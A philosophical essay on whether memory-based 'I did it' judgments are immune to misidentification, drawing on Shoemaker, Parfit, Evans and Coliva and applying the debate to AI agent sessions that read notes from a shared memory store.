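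A defender of Otto's notebook could say that the entry is a memory for both Otto and Nora. Nora then has something like quasi-memory, which lets her know that someone took tablets but doesn't guarantee that it was her. Or the defender could restore the fourth feature, so that the entry is a memory for Otto but only testimony for Nora. This seems intuitively right, but neither of them can apply it if they have forgotten who wrote which entries. Clark and Chalmers asked whether Otto would believe information that someone had inserted into his notebook by tampering, and they declined to give a general answer. To Otto, Nora's entries are much like those insertions, except that nobody meant any harm.

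Nora could make her mistake on either view, so the disagreement matters most when only one person uses the notebook. If a record counts as memory because of its role, Otto's "I took my tablets" may be as well protected as Inga's would be, until Nora starts writing in the notebook. If it depends on how Otto takes in the record, he has been identifying himself as the writer all along, and was right only because nobody else used the notebook.

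In a note, Clark and Chalmers quote a passage from a science fiction novel that illustrates the difference. A character named Zhang is so closely connected to a computer system that facts from it simply come to mind, and he wonders, "how do I know what is system and what is Zhang?" Someone who judges by role would say the connection has succeeded, while someone who cares about the source of a belief would say Zhang can no longer tell what he knows for himself from what he has learned from the system.

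For claims about who acted, how an agent takes in the record seems to matter more. Immunity depends on the basis of a judgment, and if that basis is a sentence containing "I", the reader has to move from the writer's "I" to the reader's own. Session A may make this step quickly and automatically, and may rely heavily on the store, but the "I" in the note still refers to session B.

This argument applies only to records that an agent reads as sentences. Martin and Deutscher's creatures have no sentence to interpret when they remember by means of their boxes. The models in Xu's experiment that read a partner's cache are closer to these creatures than session A is. Those models often gave the partner's priority as their own, so an agent can mistake another's past for its own even when there is no written "I" to misread.

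## The view that immunity holds only while memories stay with one person

The testimony view doesn't explain why Xu's cache-reading models reported the partner's priority as their own. Shoemaker's account of quasi-memory fits this result better because it doesn't depend on reading. He held that people can rely on the "I" in their memories because human memories stay with the people who formed them. If memories could pass from one person to another, someone could recall an act perfectly and still be wrong about who did it. Applying this to AI agents is an inference from his argument.

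### Dropping the previous awareness condition

The meaning of "remember" does not settle whether people can know from memory that they did something. If people can remember only acts they were aware of at the time, then anyone who remembers an act from the inside must have done it. But suppose people could recall other people's acts exactly as they recall their own, and we merely refused to call this remembering. A man who recalled shouting at a rally would then not know whether he was remembering it or only quasi-remembering it. To find out, he would have to establish whether he was the one who shouted, which is what he wanted to know.

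For the same reason, an agent whose instructions call a folder "your memory directory" can't tell from that name who wrote the files in it.

Shoemaker therefore asked what would happen if people had quasi-memory instead of memory. A person could then recall an act from the inside, accurately and completely, and be wrong to say "I did it" because someone else had done it. The same would be true of a recalled pain, thought or decision. A second mistake would become possible because people could recall their own acts from the viewpoint of someone who had watched them. A man who recalled seeing someone just like himself might say "That was me" when it was his twin.

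Roache (2006), in *A defence of quasi-memory*, also holds that a person who has a quasi-memory of doing something can infer from it that somebody did it, but not that they did it themselves.

Shoemaker concluded that "I" judgments based on memory are immune to misidentification only because remembering requires the previous awareness condition, that the person who remembers an event was aware of it when it happened. He thought that in the actual world people quasi-remember only their own pasts, so they never have to check whose act they are recalling. This depends on how memories are connected to the people who have them, which could have been different, and not on anything in the recalled scene. Evans disagreed, and held that an impression copied from someone else would be an illusion about one's own past.

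### Quasi-memory as a match

Shoemaker described two versions of quasi-memory. In the weaker version, a person's present state only has to match the past state of someone who was aware of the event, and no causal link between the two is needed. A woman would quasi-remember an explosion outside a theatre if her impression matched what some witness once saw, wherever and whenever that was.

She would learn almost nothing about where the explosion happened. Unlike an ordinary witness, she would have to rule out a duplicate New York anywhere in the universe at any time, which nobody could do. She would have no better right to use "here", "this" or "I". At most, she could say that at some time an event of a certain kind happened to a thing of a certain kind, near things of certain other kinds. She couldn't even tell whether two such statements were about the same thing.

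Shoemaker considered the objection that if a very recent quasi-memory closely resembles what a person sees now, it is probably her own, and she could work backwards to reconstruct her life. He replied that the resemblance is good evidence only if duplicates of the scene are rare. To find out how rare they are, she would already need a way to recognise places and things over time.

An agent that tries to recognise its own notes by their style or subject has a similar problem. Session A might think that "I refunded order 4417" sounds like something it would have done and written. But duplicate sessions are common here, as the shop's developer knows. Session B runs the same model with the same settings in the same shop, so its notes would sound like that too.

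### Two acts in a row

If a woman accurately remembers counting the money in the till and then locking the shop, it makes no sense to ask her whether the same person did both. Shoemaker argued that the question does make sense with the weaker kind of quasi-memory, though he used letters for the acts and the people rather than a concrete example.

Someone other than Vera counts the money in the till. Immediately afterwards Vera locks the shop, and as she does so she has a quasi-memory, from the inside, of counting the money. She now knows of both acts from the inside, and in the right order. Later Carl has a quasi-memory that matches Vera's state of mind at that moment, so he recalls, from the inside, counting the money and then locking the shop.

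Carl's quasi-memory is accurate because it matches a past state of knowledge. But he did neither act, and no one person did both. If Vera or Carl had claimed that one person did both, the claim would have been false, but not because of any error in their quasi-memories.

Shoemaker extended the argument to events that people only witness. A stone's roll down a hill has a top half and a bottom half. Someone could have an accurate quasi-memory of the whole roll even if two people had each seen one half, on different hills and with different stones, so there might be no stone that rolled all the way down.

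The consolidated entry "I checked the order and refunded it" has the same weakness. Session A can't infer from it that one session did both, let alone that Session A did. In one respect the entry is worse than Carl's quasi-memory, which matches a single past state of Vera's. No session ever knew of both the check and the refund from the inside.

Sessions could also produce such an entry without a merging process. Suppose session A writes "I checked the order". Session B mistakes this for its own note, refunds the order and writes "I checked the order and refunded it". A third session that opens the store is in Carl's position. This could easily happen with a progress log.

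An entry could also combine two orders, much as the quasi-memory of the hill combines two stones. The shop can prevent that by including the order number in every note. But the word "I" doesn't distinguish one session from another, because every session uses it.

### Adding a causal link

In Shoemaker's stronger version, the past state must also have caused the present one, in much the way that experiences cause memories. If causes act along unbroken paths through space and time, one could in principle trace a quasi-memory back to the event and learn when and where it happened. People could then reidentify places and things from the past. The shop's developer can trace the line about the refund in a similar way, but session A can't trace it by reading it.

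Two successive acts or thoughts may belong to different people even if they are causally linked. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines that a machine makes an exact copy of him on Mars while he remains on Earth. Just before he presses the button, he thinks, "Snow is falling." The copy wakes several minutes later, seems to remember having just had that thought, and thinks, "So it must be cold." The copy believes that he had both thoughts, but Parfit had the first, which caused the copy's apparent memory.

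How far people could trust the "I" in a causal quasi-memory depends on whether the causal links ever split or join. Shoemaker argued that if they never do, this kind of quasi-memory is simply memory. If they sometimes do, someone who recalls an act from the inside can still presume they did it unless there is evidence of a split.

Shoemaker also imagined that memories were stored in the blood, so that a transfusion could give a patient a few of the donor's memories, which the patient would recall from the inside. He compared the transfusion to a small tributary flowing into a river. The patient's own memories would have to outnumber those from any one donor, or the donor's would be the main stream. A patient who recalled an act from the inside could therefore think he was more likely to have done it than any other particular person was, unless he had evidence to the contrary.

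A session can be more likely than any other to have written a line and still probably not have written it. Suppose a session has written 30 of the 100 first-person lines in a store, and seven other sessions have written 10 each. If it reads one of these lines at random, it is three times as likely to have written the line as any other particular session, but there is a 70% chance that one of the others wrote it. A session that has just started has written none of the lines, so it lacks even this weak reason to presume that a line is its own.

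A mistake of this kind differs from mistaking another man for John. Suppose a woman recalls from the inside seeing a canary and thinks she saw it, but somebody else did. She didn't mistake anyone for herself at the time, and nobody's appearance has misled her. According to Shoemaker, she could be mistaken only by falsely believing that the causal link between the sighting and her recollection didn't split. Similarly, session A is wrong about how the line reached it. Reading the line more carefully won't correct the mistake, because the line may be an accurate record of the refund.

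### Jane's memories of Venice

In 1971 Parfit defined quasi-memory as a kind of belief. His 1984 definition, in *What We Believe Ourselves To Be*, replaces the belief with an apparent memory and makes the causal link explicit, but keeps the other two requirements.

In Parfit's main example, Jane agrees to let surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into her brain. She wakes with vivid impressions of a marble square, pigeons and a white church across the water. She recognises the church from photographs as San Giorgio in Venice. She has never been to Italy, but Paul often goes there. She also seems to remember seeing forked lightning strike both the church's bell tower and the funnel of a passing tugboat. Paul remembers seeing this, and he has kept the newspaper that reported it. Parfit concluded that Jane should not dismiss her impression as a delusion, because it is an accurate quasi-memory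 of what Paul saw.

Jane can learn about Paul's past in this way only because she knows roughly how she came to have the impressions. People don't need to know this about their ordinary memories. The content sometimes helps her tell whose experience it was, as when she seems to remember shaving "her" beard and seeing Paul's face in the mirror. But she might recall hearing a tune and have no way to tell whether she or Paul had heard it. Xu's cache-reading models may have been in a similar position, but they still gave answers.

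Parfit accepted that Jane's quasi-memories might come to her in the first person, presenting her as the one who was in Venice. This might make them seem partly false, but he thought she could separate the impression of having been there from the belief that the experience was hers. He had explained in *Personal Identity* that people automatically assume they had the experiences they seem to remember. This assumption is justified only because they don't in fact have quasi-memories of other people's experiences.

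An agent that knows several sessions write to its store is like Jane, because it has a reason to ask whose act a note records. An agent that has been told only that the store is its own memory is more like a Jane who was never told about the operation.

Parfit used quasi-memory to defend a theory of personal identity. On John Locke's view, an adult is the same person as a certain child because the adult remembers the child's experiences. Bishop Butler objected that memory presupposes identity and so can't constitute it. Marya Schechtman (2024), in *Personal identity and mental time travel*, gives the example of someone who claims to remember leading the Norman army at the Battle of Hastings. The claim seems deluded because the person making it is not William the Conqueror. But if we must know who someone is before we can tell whether they really remember, it is circular to define who they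 are by what they remember.

Parfit replied that identity can be defined through quasi-memory, because a quasi-memory requires only that someone had the experience. Jane does not become Paul by acquiring a few of his memories, because a single life contains overlapping chains of many quasi-memory connections, along with other psychological ties. Parfit counted these quasi-memory connections as strong if, over each day, there are at least half as many as in most actual lives.

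If this reply works, establishing that a recollection comes from an act in the right way does not settle whether the person recalling the act did it. "I did it" therefore needs further support once memories can move between people. John McDowell argued that theories like Parfit's are still open to an objection of Butler's kind. Buford (2009), in *Memory, Quasi-Memory, and Pseudo-Quasi-Memory*, criticises McDowell's argument using Coliva's distinction between two types of immunity.

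### Moving a memory without the life around it

Schechtman objected in 1990 that memories can't be moved as Parfit supposed. According to Philosophy of Play's *Schechtman on Personhood and Personal Identity*, she argued that part of what a memory is like is whose memory it is. If Jane receives only the scene from Paul's memory, without its connections to his life, it will seem arbitrary to her and will lack what made the memory relevant to who he is. If she receives all of it, she will seem to remember a past she never had, which is a delusion unless she is Paul. The defender of quasi-memory would then have to assume something about identity, which was Butler's complaint.

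Research on how people remember partly supports the objection. As Schechtman explains, people often alter the details of an event to fit what they know of similar ones. For example, they may remember a colleague being at a meeting she missed because she nearly always attends. Jane would presumably fill gaps in Paul's memories from her own knowledge, so copying the traces might not reproduce what Paul remembers.

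In *Further thoughts on memory*, Bernecker (2011) responded with the case of R.B., a 48-year-old man who injured his head in a car accident. R.B. could still say where he had lived and who his friends were, but he felt as though he were reporting facts about someone else. He said, "I did not own any memories that came before my injury." His sense of owning them returned gradually over about eight months. Bernecker took the case as evidence that even memories of one's own life can lack the sense of being one's own.

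*Memory and Mineness in Personal Identity* argues that Klein and Nichols, who studied R.B., give an untenable account of his memories. Even if R.B. did lose the feeling that the memories were his, they had never left his own brain, so his case doesn't show whether they would have survived a transfer to another person.

Schechtman (2011), in *Memory and identity*, accepted that some memories don't presuppose identity, but argued that no one had shown this for the memories on which theories of identity rely. Bernecker partly agreed, accepting that if a person divided into two, memories that refer to the person remembering would not count as accurate quasi-memories in the resulting people. A memory of the white church could therefore pass to Jane with less risk of error than one with the content "I saw the white church". Similarly, a note that the customer received a refund stays true whoever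 reads it, while "I refunded order 4417" becomes false if session A repeats it.

Schechtman's objection may have less force for two sessions of the same model. Sessions A and B have the same training and instructions, so session B's note may lose less in reaching session A than Paul's memory would in reaching Jane. But this similarity also makes the mistake harder to notice, because little in session B's notes would seem out of place to session A, while Jane can find clues such as Paul's beard.

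### Remembering what one only watched

Psychologists have found that people sometimes remember doing things that they only saw someone else do. This seems to threaten Shoemaker's assumption that people quasi-remember only their own pasts. Lindner, Echterhoff and colleagues reported three experiments on the effect in *Observation Inflation* (2010). Participants first performed some simple actions and only read descriptions of other actions, such as "Shake the bottle". They then watched another person perform some of the actions they had done and some that they hadn't. Two weeks later, they took a surprise test of which actions they had performed.

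Watching an action made participants more likely to falsely remember performing it. The Association for Psychological Science's *False Memories of Self-Performance Result From Watching Others’ Actions* reports that they often made this mistake after seeing the action on video. According to Memory Key, they did so even when warned about the effect.

Whether this is misidentification depends on what the participants retained. Lindner and colleagues drew on research suggesting that people who watch an action also simulate it, much as they do when they imagine performing it. If participants later mistake the simulation for a memory of acting, they have a false memory, and nothing has been transferred from the person who acted. But in a later experiment, people did a separate movement task meant to interfere with the simulation as they watched, and it didn't reduce the false claims as predicted.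 Participants may instead remember that the bottle was shaken but forget who shook it. That would be closer to misidentification in Pryor's wider sense, since they would know that someone shook the bottle and be wrong only about who.

Even then, the experiments would not refute Shoemaker. The participants originally saw the action from the outside, and he never claimed that such memories are immune to error about who acted. A participant who still recalls the action as an onlooker, but says that she did it, makes the same kind of mistake as the woman who takes her twin's reflection for her own.

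A participant who now recalls the action from the inside is a harder case. Her recollection may match what the other person experienced, so it could count as an accurate quasi-memory in the weaker sense. It would not count in the stronger sense, because it came only from what she saw, much as Kent's recollection of his first accident came only from Gray's story. Asking people only whether they performed an action can't show which kind of recollection they have.

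The claim that people quasi-remember only their own pasts therefore still stands, at least for the stronger version. But people can sincerely say "I did it" about another person's act without receiving any of that person's memories. An agent could make a similar mistake if it read "Session B refunded order 4417" and later wrote "I refunded order 4417" in a summary of its own work.

### What sharing a store changes

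People's memories stay separate without any effort because each person's are in their own brain. For an agent's store, the separation depends on who has permission to write to it. If only one agent writes there, and if reading the store counts as remembering at all, the agent's judgment "I did this" can have de facto immunity. The judgment loses that immunity if a developer lets other sessions write there too. On Shoemaker's account, though not on the testimony view, whether the judgment is immune therefore depends on the decision to share the store.

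The agent loses immunity even for true claims. Suppose session A made the refund and wrote the line about it, but the refund no longer appears in its context. If session B could have written the same line, session A could have had the same basis for its claim and been wrong about who made the refund. The developer can give session B access without changing anything in session A's context, so session A may have no sign that its claim has lost immunity.

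Session A could still be justified in saying "I refunded your order". Shoemaker allowed that if memory links seldom split, people could conclude from general knowledge that a particular link had not. Likewise, if session A knew it had written 99 of the 100 lines in the store, it could reasonably assume it had written this one. But it would then be relying on evidence about the store, which people don't need when they remember what they did.

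Permission to write to a memory store matters more here than permission to read it. Consider a store that many sessions can read but only one session, and no person, can write to. If that session records only its own acts, it can safely take every "I" in the store to refer to itself, while the other sessions can't.

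## The view that borrowed memories are illusions about oneself

Shoemaker's case against logical immunity depends on what people could learn from a transplanted memory. Larry judges "I was in the Sagrada Familia" on the basis of Earl's memory. His judgment is a misidentification only if he knows from his impression that somebody was there and is wrong only about who it was. Gareth Evans's argument in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) implies that Larry has a false impression of his own past rather than knowledge that somebody was there.

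### Why Larry has not mistaken Earl for himself

As Salje explains, Evans replied to Shoemaker that merely defining quasi-memory doesn't change what apparent memories are about. When Larry seems to remember looking up at the windows, he seems to remember himself looking up at them. The surgeons caused this impression in an unusual way, but they didn't turn it into an impression of somebody or other looking up.

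Larry is therefore thinking about the right person but believing something false about him. Salje calls this mispredication. It is the same kind of mistake as the false memory of Scotland in Coliva's example.

One can test this by asking what a person may still believe after learning that the original claim was false. Someone who remembers seeing John shout, and then learns that John was abroad, can reasonably conclude that somebody else shouted, because her memory still supports the claim that someone did. But if she seems to remember locking a shop and learns that she was in hospital that day, her apparent memory gives her no reason to conclude that somebody else locked it. Evans called this kind of inference a "shot in the dark", and Morgan takes up the phrase in *Memory without identity* to defend logical immunity. Roache allows the inference.

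If Larry learned about the surgery, he could conclude that Earl had been in the Sagrada Familia. But he would be relying on what the surgeons told him and using his impression as evidence, much as a doctor uses an X-ray. Parfit's Jane relies on her knowledge of the operation in the same way. Evans accepted that information from one person's past might reach another through such surgery, but he denied that the second person would thereby know about the first person's past in the way people know about their own by remembering.

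Evans also considered a faculty that would give people only the impression that someone had done something. He thought this was possible only if ordinary apparent memories leave out who acted, as Parfit believed. If they don't, the new faculty would not be just like memory, and we could learn little from its errors about the claims people make when they remember.

According to Salje, even philosophers who disagree with Evans about immunity tend to accept his starting point, that apparent memories seem to be of one's own past, and many psychologists treat this as a distinguishing feature of remembering events. Salje agrees that Larry makes no error of misidentification, but thinks Evans's explanation is correct only if Larry's "I" refers to Larry.

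The immunity that Evans defended does not rule out error. Larry's claim is as false as it would be if he had mistaken Earl for himself.

### Whether memory or quasi-memory comes first

Shoemaker treated memory as a special case of quasi-memory. Evans held that a transplanted impression is a memory that has gone wrong. The philosopher John McDowell, in *Reductionism and the first person* (1997), argued that quasi-memory cannot be understood apart from memory of one's own past. If he is right, Parfit can't use quasi-memory to explain what makes someone the same person over time, because anyone who understands quasi-memory already has the idea of a person with a past.

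In his reply, *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes*, Parfit separated two requirements. The first is that one can describe the links between experiences without assuming that they belong to the same person. Parfit accepted this requirement and thought quasi-memory met it. McDowell's requirement is stronger, since he wanted the whole account to be "intelligible independently of personal identity".

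Forged money illustrates the difference. One can describe a forged banknote completely by its paper, ink and printing, without mentioning real money. But someone who had never heard of real money could not understand what the forger was trying to do. In McDowell's view, quasi-memory depends on memory in a similar way.

Buford uses a distinction from Coliva's work against McDowell. A judgment that involves no step of identifying oneself may still take an identity for granted, or it may not. People who remember locking a door, for example, plainly don't work out who locked it. McDowell and Evans could cite this as a sign that memory is about oneself from the start, but the same would be true if people took for granted that their memories came from their own lives.

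McDowell's argument also seems to show more about how people understand quasi-memory than about what they can know from it. Even if people can understand quasi-memory only by comparison with memory, Jane may still be able to learn something about Paul from her impression of the lightning. Similarly, people understand forged banknotes by comparison with real ones, but can still use them to buy things.

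An agent's store easily meets Parfit's requirement, because an engineer can describe which sessions write to it and which read it without assuming that any session that reads it also writes to it. Developers introduce the comparison with a single person's past when they call the store "memory" and its contents "earlier progress".

### A memory that refers to its own cause

Evans said that apparent memories are about the person who has them, but a critic may ask why. Jordi Fernández answers that a memory refers to its own origin. James (2021) sets out this theory in *Immunity to error through misidentification and the functionalist, self-reflexive account* before criticising it.

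According to Fernández, a mental image counts as a memory of an event if it tends to make a person believe both that the event happened and that they experienced it, and if such images tend to come from having experienced it. He also claims that a memory represents its own cause. If a woman remembers lightning striking a tower, her memory represents the strike and also represents itself as caused by her having seen it.

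On this theory, a transplant always makes a memory inaccurate. Larry's impression represents itself as coming from something Larry saw, but it came from something Earl saw, so it is inaccurate even if every detail of the windows is right.

To get from there to immunity, Fernández relies on a strict definition of misidentification. A judgment such as "I was in the Sagrada Familia" involves this error only if all of the following hold:

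- The grounds for the judgment represent someone as having been there.
- Those grounds are fully accurate.
- The person judging wrongly believes that he is that someone.
- The judgment is false because of this belief.

The second condition follows Shoemaker, who wrote of "a full and accurate memory". Larry's case fails that condition, so his mistake is not misidentification. No other transplanted memory could meet it either, because such a memory would be accurate only if the person with the memory also had the original experience.

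James objects with a story from the cartoon *Bob's Burgers*. Gayle tells her family that the actress Delta Burke once winked and pointed finger pistols at her in New York. Gayle's sister Linda, who was also there, says that Burke did this to Linda instead. If Gayle is sincere and has a vivid image of the event, but Linda is right, then Gayle seems to be wrong only about whom Burke winked at. James notes that psychologists have studied similar cases, including twins who disagree about which of them a remembered event happened to.

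Fernández can answer that Gayle's memory is inaccurate, because it represents her as having experienced Burke winking at her. Her mistake therefore doesn't meet his definition of misidentification. James accepts that this follows, but argues that Fernández has defined memory's content and immunity so that misidentification is impossible. Fernández himself dismisses arguments from quasi-memory because Shoemaker did the reverse, defining it so that misidentification would be possible.

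James compares memory with pain. Someone who feels a pain can't sensibly wonder whether it is somebody else's, so immunity gives her an assurance she can use. But Gayle can sensibly wonder whether Burke winked at her or at Linda, and Fernández's theory doesn't help her find out. James adds that a person may be wrong to think that what she feels is pain without being mistaken about whose feeling it is. In such cases, immunity doesn't seem to depend on fully accurate grounds.

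The story is less damaging to Evans than to Fernández, because Gayle was there. If she learns that Burke didn't wink at her, she still has grounds to believe that he winked at someone, because she saw him do it. Larry has no such grounds, because he saw nothing in Barcelona. Gayle's case shows that a person can misidentify herself in an event she witnessed, but not that she could do so in an event she knew only through a transplant.

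Fernández's view of content is itself disputed. *Episodic memory is not immune to error through misidentification* rejects it, so the explanation of immunity that depends on this view is no more secure than the view itself.

### A man whose memories did not seem to be his

R.B., the patient whom Bernecker cited against Schechtman, reported recalling scenes from his own life without the scenes seeming to be his. This should not be possible if an apparent memory of doing something is always an apparent memory of oneself doing it. Klein and Nichols (2012) give the fullest account of the case in *Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity*, based on what R.B. told Klein in interviews.

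R.B. could recall particular scenes from before his accident whenever he wanted. He described being at the beach in New London with his family as a child, and studying with friends in a lounge at MIT. Other people confirmed that the events he recounted had happened. But the beach scene felt to him "as if I was looking at a photo of someone else's vacation". Painkillers are unlikely to explain this feeling, because he was no longer taking them when Klein tested his memory.

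Klein and Nichols considered whether R.B. merely knew facts about his past, as people know where they were born. He insisted that he was remembering scenes, and said he could relive being in the lounge. They contrasted R.B., who had never lost the scenes themselves, with another patient, who had lost most of his memories and relearned his history from other people. To that patient, the relearned past seemed like stories he had been told.

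His loss was oddly specific. Memories from after the accident seemed to be his own, and so did the fact that he had a degree from MIT. The sense of ownership returned to his older memories one at a time, and one memory might seem to be his while a connected one did not. He wasn't upset at being unable to walk, because the man who had once walked did not seem to be him.

Klein and Nichols concluded that one process supplies the remembered scene and another marks it as one's own. The two normally work together, which would explain why people find it hard to imagine one without the other. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought that nobody could remember something without being convinced that they existed at the time. Klein and Nichols take R.B.'s case as evidence that memory could lack this conviction.

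The case challenges Evans's claim that apparent memories are necessarily of oneself, but R.B. still described the beach scene as "a scene of me" and said that intellectually he had never doubted that his memories of MIT were part of his life. He may have lost part of what his memories represented, or only a feeling that usually comes with it. Evans could accept the loss of a feeling. Klein and Nichols think that a special "I" concept was probably missing, but say the nature of the deficit remains unclear. They also can't explain why the injury affected old memories and spared new ones.

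A single case can refute a claim about what is necessary if the case is described correctly. The description of R.B. rests largely on his own reports of his experience, after a head injury that also affected his attention and speech. Klein and Nichols knew of no other documented case quite like it, and the closest earlier report gave too little information for firm conclusions. R.B.'s case therefore gives some reason to think that recalling a scene and taking it to be one's own are separable, but it can't show how the two are related in most people.

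R.B. suggested that he accepted the memories because they formed a continuous pattern leading up to the present. That gave him a reason to identify the student in the lounge as himself, but it could have misled him. If surgeons had added a memory from a friend who had studied in the same lounge, it might have fitted the pattern just as well. So R.B.'s claim "I studied there" may have been open to misidentification, even if the claim is immune when other people make it from memory.

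Larry is in the opposite position to R.B., because his impression does seem to be his own. R.B.'s case shows at most that a person can have an accurate memory without a sense of ownership. It doesn't show that someone who feels ownership of another person's experience thereby knows anything about that person.

### What a written "I" contributes

Evans wrote about human memory, so applying his view to an agent's store is an inference. On that view, the wording of the record matters a great deal. If the line reads "I refunded order 4417" and works as Evans thought memory works, session A has an illusion about its own past and can't know from the line that anybody made a refund.

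Now suppose the line reads "order 4417 was refunded". Session A learns something about the order but nothing about itself. If it then tells the customer, "I refunded your order," it has added the "I", which the line doesn't contain.

The test that supported Evans's view in Larry's case counts against it in the case of the first line. Suppose the manager tells session A only that it has never issued a refund. If the line gave session A only an illusion about itself, session A should drop the whole claim, including the belief that the customer has received a refund. It might then refund the order a second time. But if session A knows that other sessions write to the store, it can instead conclude that another session issued the refund, and avoid repeating it.

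The manager didn't mention another session or say that anyone had made a refund, so session A drew its conclusion from the line and what it already knew about the store. It had good grounds all along for believing that some session had refunded the order, and was wrong only about which one.

An agent that believes it is the only writer would be closer to Larry. If it learned that it had never issued a refund, it might well decide that the note was false, perhaps because a session had recorded a refund it only planned to make. Instructions that describe the store as the agent's own memory could encourage this mistake, but they would not change what the note means, because "I" would still refer to session B.

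For Evans, an apparent memory is always about whoever has it, so Larry's impression was accurate when Earl had it and became false when Larry did. Session B's line, by contrast, remains true when session A opens the file, and only session A's repetition of it is false. The written "I" still refers to the session that wrote it, whereas the content of a memory, on Evans's view, would now be about session A.

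A closer equivalent would be the line "You refunded order 4417", addressed to whichever session opens the file. This sentence is true if session B reads it and false if session A does. Session A could accept it without thinking about who wrote it, but would still have to assume that the line was meant for it, as the bystander in Shoemaker's example did when he heard Jones say "You are a fool". Larry doesn't have to make such an assumption about his impression.

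Replacing "I" with "you" throughout the store would also show what James found unsatisfying in Fernández's account. Session A's claim would no longer involve misidentification by Fernández's definition, because the line would be inaccurate for session A. But the shop's customers would hear as many false claims as before, and a true record of what session B did would become one that is false for most of its readers.

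Evans's view may fit a model that receives another model's information without reading it as a sentence, as Xu's cache-reading models did. Both priorities may have seemed to these models to be their own, or neither may have come with any indication of whose it was. The second possibility would be more like R.B.'s condition than Larry's. An experimenter could try to distinguish the two by telling a model that the priority it named was not its own, then asking whether it still had reason to think that some agent had started with that priority.

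## The view that memory claims rest on an unspoken identity assumption

A woman who remembers locking a shop doesn't first think "I am the person this memory comes from" and then conclude that she locked it. But if a surgeon gave her reason to doubt that the memory came from her own past, she could no longer rely on it to say "I locked the shop". The philosophers Annalisa Coliva, Crispin Wright and Manuel García-Carpintero conclude that memory claims rest on an identity that people assume without reasoning from it. Coliva used this idea to reconcile Evans's claim that people don't work out whose past they remember with Shoemaker's claim that they could still be wrong about whose it is.

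All three wrote about people. If their view also holds for agents, session A may be assuming that it wrote the line about the refund even if it never considers whether it did.

### Grounds and background assumptions

According to a simple explanation that goes back to Evans, a judgment is open to misidentification only if an identification is among the reasons for it. In Coliva's red hat example, that identification is the belief that the approaching woman is Aunt Miriam.

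Wright (2012), in *Reflections on François Recanati’s ‘Immunity to error through misidentification’*, accepts most of this explanation but adds a case that it doesn't cover. A man stands a few feet from a woman in an extraordinary hat and sees, without inferring it, that his Aunt Lillian is wearing the hat. He could still be wrong about who is wearing it, because the woman could be Lillian's twin sister, whom he has never heard of.

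Wright explains the case by separating a person's reasons from what the person takes for granted. Someone looks out of the window and sees a jay in the crab apple tree. The experience is the reason for believing that a jay is there. The belief also depends on assuming that the person's eyes work and that nobody has painted a deceptive picture of the orchard on the glass. These assumptions are not among the person's reasons, but anyone who doubted them would have to doubt that the experience showed a jay.

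Nobody could have independent evidence for every assumption of this kind, since that evidence would depend on further assumptions. Wright concludes that it must sometimes be rational to take things for granted. An identity may be one of these things, and the experience itself may be unable to confirm it. Having a memory doesn't show that it comes from one's own past, just as seeing the hat doesn't distinguish Lillian from her twin.

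Morgan, who rejects this view of memory, gives a clear statement of the two tests behind it:

- **Grounds:** a claim is among a person's grounds for a judgment if the person consciously reasoned from it, or would appeal to it if someone challenged the judgment.
- **Background assumptions:** a claim is a background assumption if the person would have to give up the judgment once someone cast doubt on the claim itself.

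Morgan compares the difference to that between recalling the capital of Tuvalu unaided and recognising it when somebody says "Funafuti". If somebody asks the woman how she knows she locked the shop, she will say she remembers doing it. She is unlikely to add that the memory comes from her own past, but if somebody questions that, she will see why it matters.

On this view, claims from memory have only de facto immunity, because they are safe only while the assumption is true. Morgan compares them to the Moon, which is de facto immune from the spread of Covid-19 but not truly immune.

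In *De se thoughts and immunity to error through misidentification* (2015), García-Carpintero explains when people may rely on such an assumption. A man who sees his wife across the street can normally assume that she isn't a lookalike. If a lookalike becomes a serious possibility, he needs a positive reason to think that the woman is his wife. García-Carpintero treats Shoemaker's unusual cases the same way. He defended Shoemaker's view of memory again in *Memory-based reference and immunity to error through misidentification* (2024).

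### Evidence that someone did it

Pryor reached Shoemaker's conclusion by a different route in 1999. In his example, a man smells skunk and picks out the wrong animal, an error Wright calls which-misidentification. McGlynn (2020), in *Immunity to wh-misidentification*, sets out Pryor's conditions for this error. A person has evidence that can provide knowledge that something is F and, partly on that evidence, believes that a particular thing is F. But that thing is not F, and the evidence comes from something else that is.

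Wright describes a walker lost in a desert who finds footprints, takes them for his own and concludes that he is going round in circles. The footprints are good evidence that someone has passed that way. If they turn out to be somebody else's, the walker must withdraw "I have been here before", but he can keep "someone has been here before".

Coliva thinks that such cases contain an ordinary mistaken identity after all, namely "I am the person who made these footprints". Wright objects that the walker would then have to start from the belief that whoever made the footprints passed that way, which is almost a tautology. McGlynn suggests that the walker instead infers that the footprints are his because that best explains them. Another person with feet that size is unlikely to be wandering in the same desert.

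Pryor thought that memory gives a person a "package deal" of information, both that someone performed an act and that she performed it. If the part about her is wrong, as in a transplant, she might still know from the rest that someone did it. Pryor concluded that claims from memory lack immunity to which-misidentification, or have it only de facto.

This argument works only if the evidence that someone did it is there from the start. The philosopher Joel Smith described a man who believes that he sees a barn, and is then reliably told that his impression comes from another person, who is seeing a barn. The man can now conclude that someone sees a barn, but only because of what he was told. McGlynn agrees that such cases should not count, and that the original evidence has to support the weaker claim. He defends Pryor's notion as a real kind of mistake, but is inclined to doubt that it helps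 Shoemaker's case about memory.

### Morgan's objections to the doubt test

Morgan accepts that a person would withdraw "I was on a ship" if she began to doubt that the memory came from her own past. He denies that this reveals a background assumption, because by the same test every judgment about a particular thing would rest on one.

Suppose you judge "This soup is cold", and someone casts doubt on whether this soup is the thing whose coldness led you to make that judgment. You would then have to doubt the judgment too. By the test, you had been assuming all along that this soup was the thing whose coldness led you to call it cold. "I am in pain" would rest on a similar assumption, that I am the person whose pain led me to make that judgment. Coliva and Wright don't want that result, because they regard such reports of one's own sensations as immune in the strongest sense.

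This objection shows that the test is too generous, but it doesn't show that memory claims lack an identity assumption. Morgan's further objection concerns why the test seems to work for memory. He illustrates it with the Warren report, the official report on President Kennedy's assassination. A reader trusts the report, and so believes that there was exactly one shooter and that he had no connections to any intelligence service. A reliable critic then says, "The person who shot JFK was really an agent of the CIA." The reader gives up the belief about the shooter's connections but still believes that there was one shooter. This remaining belief can't be credited to the report alone, because the critic's phrase "the person who shot JFK" also implies that there was exactly one.

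Expressing doubt about a memory can add new information in the same way. If someone says, "You are not the person from whose past your memory derives," the phrase "the person" implies that the memory derives from somebody's past. The listener may then conclude that somebody was on a ship, but she relies partly on what she has just heard, so her conclusion doesn't show what the memory supported by itself.

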